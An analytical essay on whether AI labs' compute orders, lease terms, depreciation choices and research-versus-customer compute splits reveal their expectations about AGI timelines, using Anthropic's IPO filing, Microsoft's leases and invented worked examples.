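### When survival sets the limit

The newsvendor rule gives the highest profit on average. It treats a 10% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. A lab that goes bankrupt in the bad year isn't around for the good ones, so it needs a second limit:

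largest safe order = worst plausible revenue + spare cash − other costs

The lab should then choose the smaller of the newsvendor order and the safe order. Research does little to raise the safe order, because suppliers want cash and research results may take years to sell.

In this invented example, two labs are ordering compute for 2029, one that expects AGI soon and one that doubts it will come soon. Each dollar of compute supports $3 of revenue. Each lab also has $100 billion of other costs and $50 billion of spare cash.

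| | Revenue available | Believer's probability | Doubter's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | $150 billion | 15% | 15% |
| Steady growth | $400 billion | 25% | 75% |
| AGI | $1,500 billion | 60% | 10% |
| **Newsvendor order** | | **$500 billion** | **$133 billion** |
| **Largest safe order** | | **$100 billion** | **$100 billion** |

The believer's 67th percentile is the AGI outcome, which needs $500 billion of compute, while the doubter's is steady growth, which needs $133 billion. But in the weak year each lab would have $150 billion of revenue and $50 billion of cash. After $100 billion of other costs, each could pay for only $100 billion of compute. Both therefore order $100 billion, although the believer thinks AGI is six times as likely as the doubter does.

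Patel was right that Anthropic's caution fits someone who expects to wait ten years, but it would equally fit someone who expects to wait two, if both fear the same bad outcome.

An order far above the safe limit would be much more informative, because a reckless believer might place it but hardly any doubter would. Ordering $500 billion would raise the believer's average profit from about $78 billion to $423 billion, but with a 40% chance of bankruptcy. The doubter would lose $128 billion on average with the same order.

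In the example, the size of the order depends more on the chance of weak demand than on the chance of AGI. Suppose a lab ignores outcomes with less than a 10% chance, and the believer lowers its probability of weak demand from 15% to 5%. The believer's worst plausible revenue is then $400 billion, and its safe order rises to $350 billion. Raising the probability of AGI from 10% to 60% had no effect on the safe order.

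Amodei described a similar policy in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, and that too little capacity could send customers to competitors while too much could leave the company unable to pay.

Real believers in short timelines probably also consider weak demand less likely than doubters do, so a large order still counts a little in favour of short timelines. Outside money complicates this, because a lab that had just built AGI could presumably raise almost any sum, while a lab whose AGI was a year late would be asking for money at a very bad time.

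### What Anthropic had signed by November 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out what the company has agreed to buy, so we can test Amodei's answer against it. The company made the filing public on 26 October, amended it twice in November, and listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each.

Journalists reported several very different totals for Anthropic's commitments that autumn.

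| Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Deals with six partners in a confidential draft |
| About $800 billion | Late October | Outsiders' sums of the deals in the public filing |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | An update of Anthropic's total |

The lowest figure, $518 billion, comes from Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). It consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion of equipment leases involving the chip maker Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for AMD. Anthropic described about 80% of the total as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, and the first four items add up to almost exactly that share.

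Anthropic's October filing gave no total for its contractual obligations. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the table for them had been blank since the first confidential draft. Tom's Hardware and MarketWatch therefore added up the contracts themselves, and got roughly $800 billion and up to $807 billion respectively. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that MarketWatch's estimate mixes firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

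*Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 2 November, filled in the table. Some of the rise from $518 billion to $895.4 billion came from larger deals. Google's minimum had grown by about $10 billion since the September report, and Microsoft's by $13.5 billion. But much of the rise came from counting more contracts. Kahn found at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the October filing, including deals with Nscale and Lambda, which were not among the six partners. With chip leases, his total was as much as $750 billion, which implies about $275 billion of leases, compared with $161 billion in September.

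The $900.9 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price, according to Mint (2026). Most of that is for extra capacity from Google from 2028 to 2031.

On the other hand, Anthropic may never pay some of this total. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, or 24%, falls under agreements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met, such as the supplier finding financing or a site. That leaves $681.6 billion, or 76%. This percentage measures something different from the 80% in the September draft, since a contract can lack a termination right and still depend on the supplier delivering.

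About half of the money is due before the end of 2030. The November figures from EconoTimes give this schedule:

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic usually buys capacity only 12 to 18 months ahead, so it will probably sign many more contracts for the years after 2030. The low average for those years therefore doesn't mean that it expects to shrink.

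### Contracts it can and cannot leave

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms of the largest cloud contracts. The amount for SpaceX, which now owns xAI, comes from *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay the difference if it spends less |
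| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A similar breach, or capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Largely 90 days' notice |

The first three are take-or-pay contracts, under which Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly over their terms, these three cloud minimums cost about $34 billion a year. The SpaceX capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

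The Amazon deal is much riskier for Anthropic than the SpaceX deal. If demand collapsed, Anthropic would still owe Amazon whatever remained of the $110 billion. From early 2027, when either side can first give notice, it could leave the SpaceX deal after paying for another three months, or about $9.3 billion.

A contract like that barely counts towards the survival limit. A buyer who doubts short AGI timelines could sign it almost as readily as one who expects them, because the doubtful buyer could cancel if growth disappointed. The $120.5 billion headline figure is therefore very weak evidence of what the buyer believes about AGI, even though it is larger than Amazon's minimum.

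SpaceX can give notice too. If Anthropic expected the decisive years to be 2027 to 2029, it would presumably pay a lot to stop SpaceX, a rival, from taking back the chips during those years. Anthropic signed anyway, which is slight evidence that it doesn't expect this, or a sign that SpaceX had the only large block of chips available at the time.

The $213.8 billion of less certain commitments probably doesn't include much of the SpaceX deal. SpaceX's capacity would cost more than $30 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, but only $4.3 billion of the payments due in that period fall under agreements that could already be cancelled or had unmet conditions. Anthropic may have counted the SpaceX contracts as firm because nobody could cancel them yet. If so, the 76% overstates how much Anthropic is obliged to pay.

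### How the orders fit each expectation

Anthropic's compute commitments rise, but not nearly as fast as they should if it had ordered for the revenue that near-term AGI might bring. In that case, they should reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. Sean puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at $9.86 billion, or about $39 billion a year. Its commitments are about 1.8 times that annual rate for the year to September 2027 and average about three times that rate from then until 2030.

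Anthropic earned about $1.72 for each dollar of compute in the third quarter. At that ratio, $117 billion of compute a year would support roughly $200 billion of revenue. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica* reports that annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. Growth of a little over 40% a year would therefore be enough to fill the committed capacity. Revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, so a company that expected steady scaling could easily forecast that rate.

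The orders also look consistent with a strict survival limit. Anthropic owes $451.6 billion under its contracts from October 2026 to the end of 2030. Based on the nine-month accounts in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), its other operating costs were about $21 billion a year, which would add $89 billion over the same period. It had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit to pay these bills. The share offering and a private sale to suppliers raised another $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), though existing shareholders received some of that.

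On these figures, Anthropic could pay its bills until the end of 2030 if revenue averaged about $67 billion a year. That is almost exactly its pace in the third quarter of 2026, so it seems able to meet its commitments without further growth. Without the money from the listing, it would have needed about $93 billion a year, slightly more than its pace in October.

The calculation is rough because it ignores taxes, new hiring and any compute Anthropic buys beyond its existing contracts. Revenue could also fall rather than plateau. If a price war cut it to $40 billion a year, Anthropic would run out of money in late 2029. But for a company growing this quickly, zero growth is plausibly near the 10th percentile Amodei mentioned.

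This caution has already cost Anthropic money. In February Amodei said he had bought enough compute for strong growth but not for the full tenfold rise. Revenue then came close to that rise. If Anthropic's annualised revenue keeps growing by $10 billion a month, as it did in October, it will reach about $100 billion by the end of the year. In the third quarter Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its multi-year deals. This was the main reason that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third.

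A lab in a hurry to reach AGI would likely pay extra for immediate capacity, but so would a software company with customers waiting and an 85% margin on serving them. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had more demand than compute, so the premium alone is weak evidence of urgency about AGI.

The long contracts are similarly ambiguous. A lab might sign one because it expects AGI by 2029 and wants guaranteed capacity to run it in the 2030s, or because it expects steady scaling and wants a lower price. Suppliers that borrow to build data centres also have their own reasons to insist on long commitments. Anthropic's contract with Amazon lasts until 2036, but Anthropic could use the capacity to serve ordinary customers throughout.

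The gap between Anthropic's commitments and its customers' fits the steady-scaling expectation less well. Kahn reports that as of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's own commitments are more than 80 times as large. A company that expanded only as fast as signed orders justified would not have committed this much. Anthropic is evidently confident that demand will last, though its growth in 2026 gave it good reason to be, even without AGI. It has also been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would narrow the gap.

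Anthropic's description of its strategy suggests shorter timelines than its orders do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi identifies the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yet Anthropic could still afford its capacity contracts if that plan failed and Claude kept selling.

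The size of Anthropic's commitments should hardly change an observer's view of when its managers expect AGI. Later orders could be more informative. Suppose the industry earns $2 trillion in 2030, in line with Amodei's slowest case, and Anthropic gets a quarter of it. At his stylised ratio, Anthropic would need about $333 billion of compute that year. It has committed to an average of $117 billion a year, and the additional Google capacity might provide another $35 billion. It would need about $180 billion more and, at its usual lead times, would have to sign for it between mid-2028 and early 2029. If Anthropic signed take-or-pay contracts of that size while its revenue was still too low to pay for them, it would exceed the survival limit that has made its orders hard to interpret.

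## Owning or leasing, and how long assets are expected to last

A company that needs chips for the next five years can buy them, lease them at a fixed price for the whole period, or rent them for a few months at a time. If it buys them, it gains if they become more valuable and loses if nobody wants them. A long lease is much the same gamble, because the rent stays fixed whatever the chips are worth. A company that rents for a few months at a time can stop renting, but has to pay the market price at every renewal.

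Even if the company expects AGI by 2029, it can't choose among these options without a view on how AGI would affect the value of existing chips.

### What AGI would do to old chips

AGI might make old chips scarcer. If a few chips could do a skilled worker's job, companies would pay far more for them than today's few dollars an hour, and supply would be slow to catch up because a new chip factory takes four or five years to build. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026, when demand for better AI models helped push up rents for the H100, a chip released in 2022.

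AGI might also make old chips obsolete by helping to design chips that do ten times as much work with the same electricity. An operator short of power would then replace working chips with the new ones.

Scarcity seems more likely in the first year or two, since even a much better chip would have to be made in existing factories. But nobody has seen this happen, and two managers who both expect AGI in 2028 could reasonably disagree.

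The table below uses invented figures for the cost of five years of computing that needs $100 of chips today. Owning costs $125 including interest, and a five-year lease costs $135. Short-term rent starts at $35 a year. If AGI arrives after two years, the rent either doubles to $70 or falls to $5. Under steady scaling, the rent falls by $3 each year.

| Expectation | Own | Five-year fixed lease | Short rental |
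|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon, old chips scarcer | $125. Best, because the price is fixed and nobody can take the chips back | $135. Nearly as good, until the lease ends | $280. Worst, because rents double when the company most needs chips |
| AGI soon, old chips obsolete | $125. Poor, because the owner has already paid for outdated chips | $135. Worst, because the tenant owes three more years of rent | $85. Best, because the company can switch to newer chips |
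| Steady scaling | $125. Best, if the company can afford the purchase | $135. Good for a company that can't pay up front | $145. Useful mainly for busy periods |

A company that expects AGI soon should prefer owning to short rental if the chance of scarcity is above about 21%. A company that doubts AGI is near should also prefer owning. A purchase or a long lease therefore reveals little about when a company expects AGI.

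Short rental is more unusual, but it doesn't clearly indicate short timelines either. Someone who expects chips to improve rapidly without AGI would also choose it, as would someone who fears an AI slump.

### Microsoft's leased buildings and purchased chips

Microsoft has promised to rent a very large amount of data-centre space that it can't use yet. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that a lease begins when the landlord hands over a usable building. Until then, the tenant pays no rent and the lease stays off its balance sheet. A footnote gives the undiscounted total of the future payments.

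For Microsoft, that sum was $92.7 billion in June 2025, according to its annual filing. Wachter and Wachter give $155.1 billion for December 2025 and $196.6 billion for March 2026. It had reached $329.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Reports Over $130 Billion In New Data Center Leases*. The increase that quarter was by far the largest, and it followed a pause in leasing through much of 2025.

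The leases in the June 2026 figure start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and last from one to 20 years, according to BTW Media. A year earlier, the latest start date was fiscal 2031. Sean gives fiscal 2034 as the end of the range in Microsoft's latest filing, so the company has kept committing further ahead.

If the average lease lasted 15 years, which is a guess, $329.1 billion would come to about $22 billion a year. Microsoft's cloud business earned $214 billion in the year to June 2026, so it could afford this without AGI, provided customers keep renewing. On its July earnings call, Microsoft put the average duration of its customers' commitments at 2.3 years, while some of its own leases last two decades.

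This pattern fits the steady-scaling expectation well, because some of the buildings will open too late to help anyone build AGI by 2029. Microsoft doesn't disclose the amount starting each year, which would be the useful figure, or how much depends on unmet conditions.

A shortage of space is a simpler explanation for the jump after the pause than a sudden change of mind about AGI, since revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, grew 43% in the June quarter. Sean counts about $1.3 trillion of leases not yet begun at Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together. Meta's total rose 27.5% in one quarter and Alphabet's rose 53.2%. Because all five companies face the same shortage, their leases are not independent judgements about the 2030s.

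Microsoft mostly buys its chips. Short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up two-thirds of its capital expenditure in the June quarter. The remaining third included $5.6 billion of *finance leases*, mostly for large data-centre sites. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase, because the tenant takes over most of the asset's useful life or value. They treat other leases, called *operating leases*, more like rent.

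Microsoft's balance sheet shows the same preference for buying. From June 2025 to March 2026, its property and equipment grew from $205 billion to $283 billion, while its operating-lease assets stayed near $24 billion. The property figure includes finance leases, so Microsoft doesn't own all of it.

Analysts asked in July how Microsoft would cope if the industry had built too much. Amy Hood, its finance chief, replied that most of its capital spending was on short-lived assets, so it could adjust its pace if demand slowed, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The two-thirds share spent on these assets is weak evidence for either short or long timelines. A manager who expected steady scaling would value the flexibility, and one racing towards AGI would also spend most of the budget on processors, because they do the computing.

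Capital expenditure also leaves out some of the computing Microsoft uses. Wachter and Wachter note that when Microsoft rents finished capacity from a specialist such as CoreWeave, the payments normally count as an operating expense. A company that switched from building to renting could therefore appear to have lost interest in AI while using just as many chips.

### Anthropic's five-year leases

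Anthropic used to get its computing power as a cloud service, with a supplier providing the chips, the building and the staff. Under a strategy it is now developing, called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the computing equipment, while outside partners provide the land and power and run the data centres, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Anthropic wants to depend less on cloud suppliers that also compete with it in AI.

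Paying for a powered building and chips separately could also save Anthropic money. 22V Research (2026) puts the cost of a powered building at about $2 million a year per megawatt. Recent contracts with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda cost about $16 million a year per megawatt, including chips. The savings would be smaller than the difference between these figures, because the first doesn't include chips.

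Jensen Huang's figures for an Nvidia site imply about $39 million of equipment per megawatt. Spread over five years at 10% interest, that costs $10.3 million a year, and the building brings the total to $12.3 million. On this rough estimate, Anthropic would save nearly a quarter by owning instead of leasing, before paying for electricity and staff. It could want that saving whether it expected AGI in 2028 or 2040.

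Most of the leased equipment will be TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with the chip maker Broadcom. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would get several gigawatts of new TPU capacity starting in 2027. Its five-year leases involving Broadcom come to about $161.2 billion before interest. Most of that appears to be a single $125.2 billion lease, at about $25 billion a year.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of that lease, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic acknowledges that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender could create conflicts of interest. If Anthropic defaults, a large part of the rent could become due at once, and the company might not be able to use Broadcom's loan to pay it.

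In a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, Broadcom bears part of the risk that nobody else will want the chips Anthropic leases. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that if Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom will cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding.

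If Anthropic stopped paying when it owed $40 billion, and the equipment then sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay the lenders $14 billion to bring their recovery up to $29 billion. The lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks TPUs are harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them.

The guarantee protects lenders if Anthropic defaults, but it doesn't protect Anthropic if the chips become outdated. Anthropic would still be paying rent in 2032 on equipment delivered in 2027, and Tom's Hardware reports that it can't leave the Broadcom leases except on default.

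This counts against one combination in the table. A lab that expected AGI by 2029 and thought it would quickly make existing chips obsolete should try hard to avoid a five-year lease. Dario Amodei's timelines are that short, so he may expect the chips to stay useful after AGI. But the lenders could just as easily have set the terms. Five years is close to the life that technology companies assume for such equipment, and a shorter lease would leave more of the cost to recover from someone else.

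If Anthropic expects AGI to make chips scarcer, it should put a high value on having the right, when the lease ends, to extend it or to buy the chips at a price fixed today. Paying extra for that right would be better evidence of this belief than the five-year term.

Anthropic also rented chips at short notice in the third quarter of 2026 because customers wanted more computing capacity than it had reserved. The rentals therefore don't show that it was avoiding long commitments.

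### How useful life changes reported profit

The useful life a company assumes for its servers can greatly change its reported profit. Suppose a company spends $60 billion on servers, earns $30 billion a year from them before depreciation, and assumes they will be worth nothing at the end of their lives.

| Useful life | Depreciation each year | Profit in each of the first three years | Value in the accounts after three years |
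|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Five years | $12 billion | $18 billion | $24 billion |
| Three years | $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |

Assuming a three-year life instead of a six-year one halves the company's reported profit at first, but leaves no depreciation on these servers in years four to six. If the company assumes six years and the servers turn out to be useless after three, it has to write off the remaining $30 billion at once.

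The expected life of buildings can also distort the figures. CNA's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates as cash keeps flowing from AI* reports that in July 2026 Microsoft lowered its capital expenditure forecast for the calendar year from $190 billion to $175 billion, although its spending plans hadn't changed. The forecast fell because Microsoft extended the expected life of its buildings from 15 years to 25. According to techstock01's *Microsoft*, more of the company's future leases will therefore count as operating leases, which it excludes from capital expenditure, unlike finance leases.

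One common test counts a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so the new estimate can change how Microsoft classifies the same contract. The $15 billion reduction does not reflect a loss of faith in AI.

### The dispute over server lives

In their annual reports, the four largest builders disclosed these changes to server lives between 2022 and 2025:

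| Company | Change | Effective from |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four years to six | July 2022 |
| Alphabet | Four years to six | January 2023 |
| Amazon | Five years to six | January 2024 |
| Amazon | Six years back to five, for some servers and network equipment | January 2025 |
| Meta | Five years to five and a half, for certain servers and network equipment | January 2025 |

Meta expected its longer asset lives to reduce depreciation by about $2.9 billion in 2025. Amazon expected its shorter lives to reduce operating profit by about $0.7 billion that year, and said it made the change because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI.

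In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued on X that companies were spreading the cost of Nvidia equipment over much longer periods than its product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's profits by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%.

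Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they actually run them that long. It added that the A100, released in 2020, was still heavily used and profitable. CoreWeave's CEO, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that his company's A100s were fully booked. He also said that when a batch of H100s came off contract, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Both companies have an interest in long chip lives, since Nvidia sells the chips and CoreWeave borrows to buy them.

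Burry's case is weaker than it looks if it rests mainly on the product cycle. Old chips keep working after new ones come out, and the median rent for chips released from 2020 to 2023 was higher in November 2026 than two years earlier, though the shortage has helped keep 2026 rents high. He may still be right about some of the accounts. If a chip runs for six years but earns most of its money in the first three, equal yearly depreciation charges would overstate the early profits.

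Burry expects ordinary product improvements to erode the chips' value, and his critics point to ordinary customers who still rent them, so neither argument depends much on AGI.

Accounting rules require a company to estimate how long it will use an asset. Its managers have to justify the estimate to auditors, usually with records of how long earlier equipment lasted. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028 would be hard to defend to those auditors. Managers also have a reason to prefer longer estimates, because these raise reported profits for the next few years.

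Even if managers did include their beliefs about AGI when estimating how long equipment will last, an observer wouldn't know whether a longer or a shorter estimate meant they expected AGI soon. Managers would lengthen their estimates if they expected equipment to be scarce and shorten them if they expected it to become obsolete. In January 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its equipment and Meta lengthened its estimate for some of its own, but these changes alone don't show that one company had become more confident about AGI and the other less.

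### Lease and power choices that would reveal more

A contract is better evidence than an accounting estimate because the company is bound by its terms. Suppose a lab rented as many chips as it could get for immediate use but refused every lease longer than three years, even though five-year leases were available and cheaper. The lab would probably expect something to make today's chips much less valuable by about 2030. Fear of an AI slump would be an unlikely explanation, because the lab would be renting so many chips now.

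Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of believers in near-term AGI would do this but only 3% of doubters would. If a lab does this, an observer who started with a 30% chance that the lab was a believer should raise it to 68%. Most believers wouldn't do it, either because they expect scarcity or because no lender would offer the terms. Signing a five-year lease is therefore only slight evidence against belief in near-term AGI.

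The observer would also need to rule out ordinary reasons for refusing long leases. A lab that doesn't expect AGI could still refuse them because it expects a much better chip in 2029.

Buying power equipment that lasts 20 years would tend to suggest longer timelines. A company that orders a gas turbine in late 2026 may have to wait until 2031 for it, and then needs years of electricity sales or savings to recover the cost. If its money is limited and it expects AGI by 2029, it should instead rent generators that are available next year, even at a much higher price per unit of electricity. Choosing the turbine over the generators would therefore be moderate evidence of longer timelines. The evidence would be weaker if the company could easily sell the turbine or had enough money for both.

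Long leases on sites with power are already common, and they are much less informative about timelines. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf, a data-centre developer. At 22V Research's price for a powered building, that would cost Anthropic about $800 million a year, compared with about $25 billion a year for the largest TPU lease. Anthropic has committed to the TPUs for five years. Whether AGI is near or far, it makes sense to commit for longer to the building, which costs much less and which another company could probably reuse.

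A company's decision to stop buying something could be more telling. If Microsoft stopped signing leases for buildings that open after 2029 but filled its existing data centres with chips as fast as possible, it would be favouring the next three years over the 2030s. In the first half of 2026 it bought plenty of chips, but it also added $174 billion to its leases that had not yet begun.

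## Dividing computing power among training, research and customers

A company that has bought or leased its chips still has to decide what to run on them. An hour that a chip spends on research is an hour the company can't sell, so the division is a clue to how much revenue it will give up today for better models later. AI labs use their compute in four main ways:

- final training runs, which produce the models a lab releases;
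- experiments, which test ideas on a smaller scale and often lead nowhere;
- internal use, in which staff run the lab's own models to write code or help with research;
- inference for users, both paying customers and people on free plans.

Final training runs can be a fairly small part of a developer's compute spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. The final runs for released models took a minority of the $5 billion.

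A lab that expects AGI by 2029 should be more willing than other labs to sacrifice sales for research. Revenue earned in 2026 is useful to it mainly for buying more chips, and investors may be able to supply that money instead, but they can't replace a lost year of research. If being first to AGI is worth trillions of dollars, finishing a few months behind a rival could cost the lab far more than a year's sales. A lab that expects steady scaling also needs research, because customers will leave if its models fall behind, but it has a decade to recover from a slow year.

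### Amodei's case for about half

Dario Amodei expects something beyond AGI within about three years, but he doesn't think a lab should put nearly all its compute into research. In his interview with Patel, he described a simplified lab that uses half its compute for research, though he stressed that the numbers were illustrative and that half was not exactly Anthropic's target.

Amodei argued that a lab that served no customers would have no revenue and couldn't raise money or sign compute deals for the following year, while one that stopped training would fall behind and lose its customers. Between these extremes, he expected diminishing returns, because he thought models improve with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling brings about the same gain. If a lab with $100 billion of compute raised its research share from 50% to 70%, it would spend another $20 billion to get only 1.4 times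 as much research compute. He thought it might do better to spend that money on serving customers or hiring engineers.

He also said that labs don't fully control the split, because they order compute before they know how much customers will want. If demand is lower than expected, the lab has plenty of chips for research but loses money. If demand is higher, the lab makes a larger profit but has less compute left for research.

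### Deriving the best share

A small model makes the argument about diminishing returns more precise. Suppose a lab has already paid for compute worth *C* and uses a share *s* of it for research. Each dollar of compute that serves customers brings in *m* dollars, after any costs other than compute. *A* is what it would be worth to the lab to have about 2.72 times as much research compute (2.72 is the base of natural logarithms). The lab chooses *s* to maximise

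*A* × log(*sC*) + *m* × (1 − *s*) × *C*

Raising *s* slightly increases the first term at a rate of *A*/*s* and reduces the second at a rate of *mC*. The lab should stop where the two rates are equal, which gives

*s* = *A* / (*mC*)

In Amodei's example, *C* is $100 billion, and $50 billion of it supports $150 billion of revenue, so *m* is 3. The best share is therefore half if *A* is $150 billion. The table shows the best share for other values, assuming that customers would buy whatever the lab offered.

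| Value of 2.72 times the research compute (*A*) | Best research share | Revenue | Revenue minus compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 20% | $240 billion | $140 billion |
| $150 billion | 50% | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | 70% | $90 billion | −$10 billion |
| $300 billion or more | 100% | None | −$100 billion |

Moving from 50% to 70% would cost the lab $60 billion of revenue. The extra research would be worth *A* × log(1.4), or about a third of *A*. Amodei's advice against the extra $20 billion is therefore right only if *A* is below about $178 billion.

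Diminishing returns alone don't keep research's share near half. The best research budget in dollars, *sC*, equals *A*/*m*, which doesn't depend on how much compute the lab has. If a lab doubled its compute and changed nothing else, its best research budget would stay the same, so research's share would halve. The share stays constant only if *A* grows as fast as the lab's compute. That is plausible, since a better model is worth more to a lab with more customers, but it is an assumption about the business.

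### How expecting AGI changes the share

Suppose the $150 billion covers only the commercial value of better models, and being first to AGI would be worth another $3 trillion. A believer in near-term AGI might think that 2.72 times as much research this year would raise the lab's chance of being first by two percentage points, which adds $60 billion to *A* and raises the best share to 70%. A doubter might expect this year's research to barely affect a race that ends in 2037 and put the effect at 0.2 points, which adds $6 billion and makes the best share 52%.

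These invented numbers depend on what the lab thinks extra research would change. A manager who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2028, and that extra research won't affect who builds it, has no reason to increase *A*. Short timelines favour research only if the lab thinks the research can influence when AGI arrives, who builds it first or how well it turns out.

Money also limits the share of compute a lab can give to research. With *m* at 3, a lab needs to use a third of its compute for customers to pay the $100 billion bill. Without outside money, its research share can't exceed 67%, even if its managers are convinced that AGI is near.

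### Whether AI researchers would change the answer

Patel objected that Amodei was treating half as a constant. He argued that if AI progress is fast and more compute makes it faster, a lab should go above half and accept the losses. Patel's earlier suggestion that AI geniuses could do AI research also supports going above half, because their discoveries would make later research more productive. Amodei replied that he was talking about diminishing returns on spending beyond $50 billion a year. Patel answered that even the diminished returns on a genius could be quite high.

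Patel could mean that *A* is larger than Amodei thinks, or that returns aren't logarithmic. With logarithmic returns, a lab that doubles its estimate of the value of research should double its research budget. If returns grow with the square root of research compute, the lab should quadruple the budget, as long as it has enough chips. The split would then depend much more strongly on the lab's beliefs about AGI, so observers could learn more about those beliefs from it.

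Amodei has some evidence for the logarithm. He said that models improve logarithmically both early in training, when they learn from huge amounts of text, and later, when they practise tasks such as competition mathematics. But this describes the effect of putting more compute into a known method. AI researchers might find better methods, and the returns to that research could be quite different.

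### What a planned profit in 2028 implies

Patel also noted that Anthropic had told investors it planned to be profitable from 2028, when Amodei's geniuses might well exist. Patel thought this would be exactly the time to reinvest and build more of them. He argued that a company that takes a profit is in effect admitting that others can do more with the money.

Amodei answered that a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it, so Anthropic might be profitable in 2026. He explained how a lab can lose money even when its models are profitable. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But that year the lab also spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion overall. Once training budgets stop growing so fast, the company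 becomes profitable.

Anthropic's results later gave some support to the point about demand. The company was profitable in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue grew about 144% in three months, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

But forecasting errors can't explain a profit that the company plans. In Amodei's example, a lab that predicts demand perfectly still makes $50 billion because it keeps research at half of its compute. It could move about $17 billion of compute from customers to research and break even. If it plans to keep the profit, it must think the extra research is worth less than the sales. Patel is right that the plan fits the steady-scaling expectation somewhat better, but this is weak evidence because the plan was for investors, who want to see profits.

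### How Anthropic divided its compute

Tom's Hardware used the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing to compare how the company divided its computing power in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. It estimated the figures for free access and research.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
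| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |

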